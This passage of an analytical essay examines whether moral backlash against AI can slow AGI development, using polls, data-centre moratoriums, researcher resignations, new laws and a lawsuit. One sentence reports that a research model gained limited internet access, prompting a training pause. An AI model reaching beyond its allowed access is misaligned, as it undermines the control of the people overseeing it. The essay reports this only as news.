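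The psychologists then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity. Most also gave two other answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction, saying that a small amount of what they opposed is as wrong as a large amount and that it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs. An earlier version of the work, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, covered four uses and reports that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits.

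If 55% of opponents are unmovable at both ends of that range, moral opponents would make up about 3% of the public at the low end and 24% at the high end. The 55% is illustrative, since the published summary gives no figure beyond "most". Even 24% is a minority, but about a quarter of the country would be far more than the few million committed people Miller thought might be enough.

In the last study, the psychologists invited earlier participants back, 75 or 573 days after the original surveys, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42% less if their moralization score had been one standard deviation higher, which on a bell curve is the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than about 84% of people. So the attitude lasts, and people will give up a benefit for it. The study can't show that moral conviction caused the whole difference,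 because people who moralize AI may also have less practice using it.

Consequence insensitivity is an imperfect test because someone asked to suppose that AI proved beneficial may not believe it, and may answer no because they are thinking of the AI they expect to get. The psychologists found that people who moralized AI usually defended their position in practical terms. They could have been rationalizing a gut feeling, or they could have had practical reasons that they held very firmly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, gave a simpler explanation of the wider backlash in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He thinks many Americans have watched 20 years of new technology and doubt that they'll be among the winners. Money or secure jobs might win these people over.

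Michael Inzlicht, one of the psychologists, stresses that the people who moralize AI are a loud minority. He says this when introducing a co-author's essay in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026). But the minority could grow. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, reports that people are more likely to treat a moral view as objective fact when they think others share it. If Miller is right that worried people don't know they're in the majority, seeing the polls might harden their views, although learning that others are worried is different from learning that they think AI is wrong.

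None of this research measures stigma against AI developers, which Miller's argument depends on most. Sociologists commonly measure such stigma by asking people whether they would accept a member of some group as a colleague, a neighbour or a relative by marriage. None of these surveys included that question about AI researchers. The nearest figure is Gallup's finding that only 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, but people distrust many businesses whose employees they would still accept socially.

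Personal stigma does exist in the arts, but it falls on people who use AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, report that writers have lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs because others suspected them of using AI. They also cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. This closely resembles the ostracism Miller described, and it developed within about four years of ChatGPT's release. But artists have an unusually direct grievance, and they can punish one another much more easily than they can punish an engineer at OpenAI.

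### Whether anger spreads from one kind of AI to another

The evidence on whether AI is too broad to stigmatize, as Miller's critics argued, looks contradictory at first.

In Miller's favor, the moralization study found that a single factor best explained people's attitudes toward different uses of AI. Someone who morally opposed AI art was also likely to oppose AI in law, as if both judgments came from one general feeling about AI.

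Some evidence supports the critics, because people judge different uses of AI very differently. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues had 589 Americans each rate how acceptable 12 out of 100 actions involving AI were, from 1 to 7. Average scores ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking your AI assistant. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) likewise reports that people's moral concerns are more closely related to the use than to their personal characteristics.

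Both results can be true, because one is about differences between people and the other is about differences between uses of AI. Some people are more hostile than others to every kind of AI, while nearly everyone prefers an AI that drafts emails to one that launches missiles.

Participants in the Eriksson study also marked whether each action was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The researchers then predicted each action's average acceptability using a model fitted to the other 99 actions. The five qualities explained 91% of the variation, while risk and benefit alone explained 70%. Some of that accuracy may come from people ascribing bad qualities to whatever they already disliked, and in a stricter test that corrected for this, the qualities explained 47%. So people seem to object to some uses because they find them dishonest or unnatural,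 apart from any danger. This fits Miller's account of disgust, but it also means that people may not condemn a use that lacks those qualities.

People who had tried a use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, with a moderate typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. Familiarity may reduce hostility, or people may avoid what they already dislike. Young Americans give reason to doubt the first explanation, because they report knowing the most about AI and have soured on it the fastest.

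Neither the single factor nor the ratings show that a scandal in one part of AI damages public opinion of another. To test that, researchers would have to show people a story about deepfake pornography and see whether it lowered their opinion of a laboratory building AGI.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single, clear meaning, since people use the word for methods, products, data centres and machines that don't exist yet. They think this confusion feeds a moral panic, in which the public reduces a complicated set of problems to one stylized threat. Protesters carry posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use. In Montreal, vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute.

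Luccioni and LaCroix object to all this because they think it helps the companies by making their products look more powerful than they are. They treat the fear of extinction as inflated, which many AI researchers dispute. Whoever is right, Luccioni and LaCroix's examples count against the breadth objection, because people evidently get angry even when the target is vague. The graffiti at Mila is also a small case of moral contagion.

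Their analysis is less helpful to Miller on who gets the blame. In sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, the public picks out a group of people as "folk devils". Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic differs because its target is an imaginary, humanlike version of commercial software. If the public hates "AI" in the abstract, its developers might escape the personal shame that Miller expects to drive them out.

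### Jobs, sex and violence

Unemployment has affected opinion more clearly than Miller's other two triggers. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected losses within ten years. But people mostly expect these losses to affect others. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, while 48% weren't concerned at all. Office workers, whom Miller expected to lead the opposition, were no more pessimistic about the job market than manual workers.

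Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the workforce, and some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. So people began to fear losing jobs to AI before any mass unemployment, and before 2028, the earliest date Miller gave.

Sexual uses provoke the disgust Miller predicted. In the Eriksson study, 97% of the people who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, the highest figure among the 100 actions. Few people seem to use AI this way. Only 5% told Quinnipiac they had used it for companionship, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support.

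Deepfakes have caused a larger scandal. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Neither government blocked rival chatbots, which the critics would have predicted.

Surveys about AI and violence mostly cover military uses, whereas Miller was thinking of terrorists, hackers and stalkers. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69% were opposed. A shocking attack could therefore add to widespread unease, but so far concern about jobs has been a more familiar reason for Americans to dislike AI.

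### Protests and attacks

Luccioni and LaCroix describe mostly peaceful opposition, as Miller predicted, including protests in India, Britain and France and students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. But they also report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and count the vandalism at Mila among the extreme cases.

Both were attacks on property, and a few incidents don't make a movement violent. But they do support the doubt that campaigners could control how much stigma they create, and campaigners can't control whom it targets either. Oliver Habryka feared that stigma would hit the wrong people, and this more or less happened in Montreal, where the attack was on Mila, the institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction.

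## Has the opposition reached AI's researchers, money, suppliers and laws?

Public anger has affected AI companies mainly by restricting data centre construction, on which American towns and counties have passed more than 300 moratoriums. Investors are still funding AI, however, and the best models are improving faster than before. The motive behind each restriction matters because companies can settle practical objections more easily than moral ones.

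### Researchers

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. Yoshua Bengio then wrote a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

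Coxon and Robinson had moral objections to how the companies behaved, whereas Miller expected researchers to leave because their families and friends shunned them. If people like Coxon and Robinson follow Bengio's advice, the companies will lose staff who might have argued for caution and keep those who are happy to go faster. The resignations could therefore speed AI up, unless the publicity persuades governments to step in.

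Many more insiders have stayed in their jobs but want to be able to slow AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and this one didn't commit anyone to stop working.

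The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. In a podcast interview that Qureshi recorded in June 2026, she said that the label with the lowest status in Silicon Valley is "doomer", a word for people who fear AI and want to slow it down, and that people there gain status by building something disruptive. She thinks this discourages young people from working on safety. Sun also cites the salaries companies pay as evidence that talent is scarce. Her account of who gets respect suggests that these salaries aren't compensation for doing shameful work.

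Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. They already believe their work will hurt a lot of people, at least for a while, and they continue anyway. Her evidence is informal, since some of the researchers were her friends, and she gave the interview before Coxon resigned. Still, it fits the objection from Miller's readers that AI developers care mostly about what other AI developers think.

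Some of the hostility has turned violent. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Fear of attack might drive some people out of AI, but Miller forecast a peaceful movement.

### Investors and lenders

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, according to a Xinhua report of November 2026. Its profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Selling a company's shares hurts it mainly when it needs to raise money, and Nvidia doesn't need to while its profits are this high.

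The large cloud companies are more exposed because they borrow. They were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Reuters report on a warning from the Bank of England. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect. If those profits don't come, lenders could pull back and slow AI more than any campaign has. They would be doing so because they feared losing money, so the slowdown wouldn't be the result of a moral backlash.

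These figures don't suggest that investors are avoiding AI on ethical grounds. Some shareholders have applied milder pressure. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, proposed that Apple publish a report on its use of AI, and about 37% of the votes supported it. Refusing to invest in AI at all would be expensive, because it would mean giving up Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which make up a large part of the stock market. An investor who drops tobacco can still own nearly the whole market.

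Local opposition can still cost investors money by holding up construction. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre development in New Mexico. They attribute the delays to local opposition, permits and problems with the power supply.

### Why people oppose data centres

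In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The comparison matters because nuclear power is Miller's best precedent. Opposition to data centres also extends beyond people's own areas. In October, ABC News found that about two-thirds opposed new ones anywhere in the United States.

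Most opponents give practical reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), an analysis of Reddit, supports the same conclusion. It used a language model to sort 798 posts about data centres as for, against or neutral. Posts against outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1, but that ratio is partly a product of the method, because the model was instructed to count any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposition. Resource use made up 42.8% of the opposing arguments, and secrecy and disputes over the choice of site made up another 34.2%. Posts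 with emotional or provocative political framing drew the most engagement, while comments about water and power drew less.

Researchers at the University of Virginia think the practical reasons hide opposition to the AI industry itself. In their randomized survey experiment, people weighed the pros and cons of warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, but when they judged a data centre they were judging the whole AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, links the opposition to anxiety about AI and to distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government. One of the researchers, Maura Austin, told Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers". Sun gives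 a similar explanation, that ordinary people don't know anyone at an AI company and that protesting against a data centre is one of the few ways they can influence the industry.

Andy Masley reviewed the polls and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, which is summed up in the title of TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). The best evidence for his view is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, which reports that opposition to local data centres rose 12 percentage points from early 2026, to 61%, while views of AI stayed the same. A change in views of AI therefore can't explain the rise. But those views could still explain why opposition was high to begin with, or people who already disliked AI may have only recently connected it with local data centres.

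People's stated motives can't settle whether their opposition is moral, since moral opponents of AI tend to give practical reasons too. What would satisfy them is better evidence. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who won the Texas governor's race in November 2026 after promising to halt new data center permits, wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, to hire licensed union labour and to give communities a say. "It is not that I hate data centers," she said after her victory (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Developers can meet conditions like hers, and some have started offering credits on household electricity bills. People don't usually negotiate like this over something they think is evil. Anger at the AI industry probably strengthens the opposition, but the demands are mostly about money, resources and control.

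### How much construction the restrictions delay

Local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause, which stops environmental permits for new data centres that would use 50 megawatts or more. ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers* lists energy, water, air quality and noise as the reasons.

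Voters then favored restriction in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on November 3. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 17 of the measures created full or partial bans, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine were non-binding, and the rest included short pauses and decisions about particular pieces of land.

Estimates of the damage to AI companies differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals include delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and a developer that loses one site may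 build on another.

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project and found much less disruption. Only three projects, with about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums (11%), were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That figure leaves out the state permit freeze in Texas. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected permit until the pause was over.

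Many projects would be late even without opponents. In February, Clark and Halsey (2026) judged in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that old power grids and slow connections to them were a far greater risk to construction than community opposition. In August, Korolov (2026) found in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. A moratorium adds no delay if the site would have spent the same months waiting for electricity.

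Public anger in Texas quickly changed the governor's policy on data centres, but the effect soon wore off. In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, called the state the "epicenter of AI development". After rural communities turned against data centres, he ordered an audit of their connections to the grid, and on September 21, 2026, he halted their environmental permits, though the agency's computer system still approved some automatically. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first was for a gas-fired plant to power a SpaceX data centre.

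The restrictions could matter more in 2028. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) said in SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027. They expected another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, most of it not yet under construction and close to 30% of it in Texas. Hinojosa takes office there in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections, which might not take effect until September.

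Texas's share of the 2028 capacity is about 18.7 gigawatts. If builders would otherwise have finished it at an even rate through the year, a six-month delay to every project would push half of it, about 9 gigawatts or 15% of the national total, into 2029. This rough estimate is an upper limit because some projects won't need new permits and others can absorb a delay, but it is far more than the local moratoriums have achieved.

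### Laws, elections and a lawsuit

Most of the new AI laws make companies disclose information or submit to audits. They don't make anyone wait.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect | Would it delay development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
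| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Not directly |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Proposal | Government power to block risky training, and a waiting period | Yes |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Filed in November 2026 | A halt to further development of the most advanced models | Yes, if it succeeds |

The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That's less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Audits could eventually cause delay if an auditor found something alarming, but a company could also pass every audit and train its next model on schedule. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the souring of opinion on AI in 2026 can't have caused that law.

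Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If four such models came before AGI, the waits would total 240 to 360 days, minus any time the companies would have spent on testing anyway. Amodei's reason is safety, and he opposes a general pause. A proposal from the head of an AI company is odd evidence for a backlash, though public anger could help him get it through Congress.

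The lawsuit is closer to Miller's suggestion that prosecutors could use existing laws against AI companies. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen also exposed the permits that got through the freeze in Texas, so at least one group is opposing both the buildings and the models.

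Congress may become more willing to act. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and 56% of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Mesa reports. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, so we can't tell fear of AGI from anger about electricity bills in the result. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI probably didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would have to sign it, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", ABC News reports.

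### Pauses and the pace of progress

Several events interrupted AI companies in 2026. According to an October article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist mainly to protect national security, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported in a story about the company rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

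None of these interruptions looks like the result of moral stigma. Coxon's resignation had drawn a lot of public attention to AI risk that September, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to justify stopping, but a model getting onto the internet was reason enough. The interruptions were also short, and would add up to about six weeks even if each had stopped the entire industry.

Meanwhile, progress sped up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. But it makes driving researchers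 away a less promising way to slow AI, since a company can give more of a departing researcher's work to its own models.

Faster progress doesn't by itself refute Miller, because his claim compares the actual world with one that has no backlash. AI could arrive earlier than everyone expected in 2023 and still arrive later than it would have if nobody had objected. Let W be the amount of progress still needed for AGI, v the yearly pace without a backlash, and c the fraction of that pace that the backlash removes. Then:

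Delay = (W / v) × c / (1 − c)

If AGI is 10 years away at the old pace and a backlash slows progress by a tenth, the delay is 10 × 0.1 / 0.9 years, or about 13 months. If the pace doubles, AGI is 5 years away and the same backlash delays it by half as much, just under 7 months.

Estimating the size of c is the hard part. Local moratoriums are likely to delay 2.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. The effect on AI research is probably smaller, because companies can move work to other data centres and get more out of the chips they already have. A long freeze in Texas would raise the figure for 2028, but only if AGI still depended on the missing data centres then.
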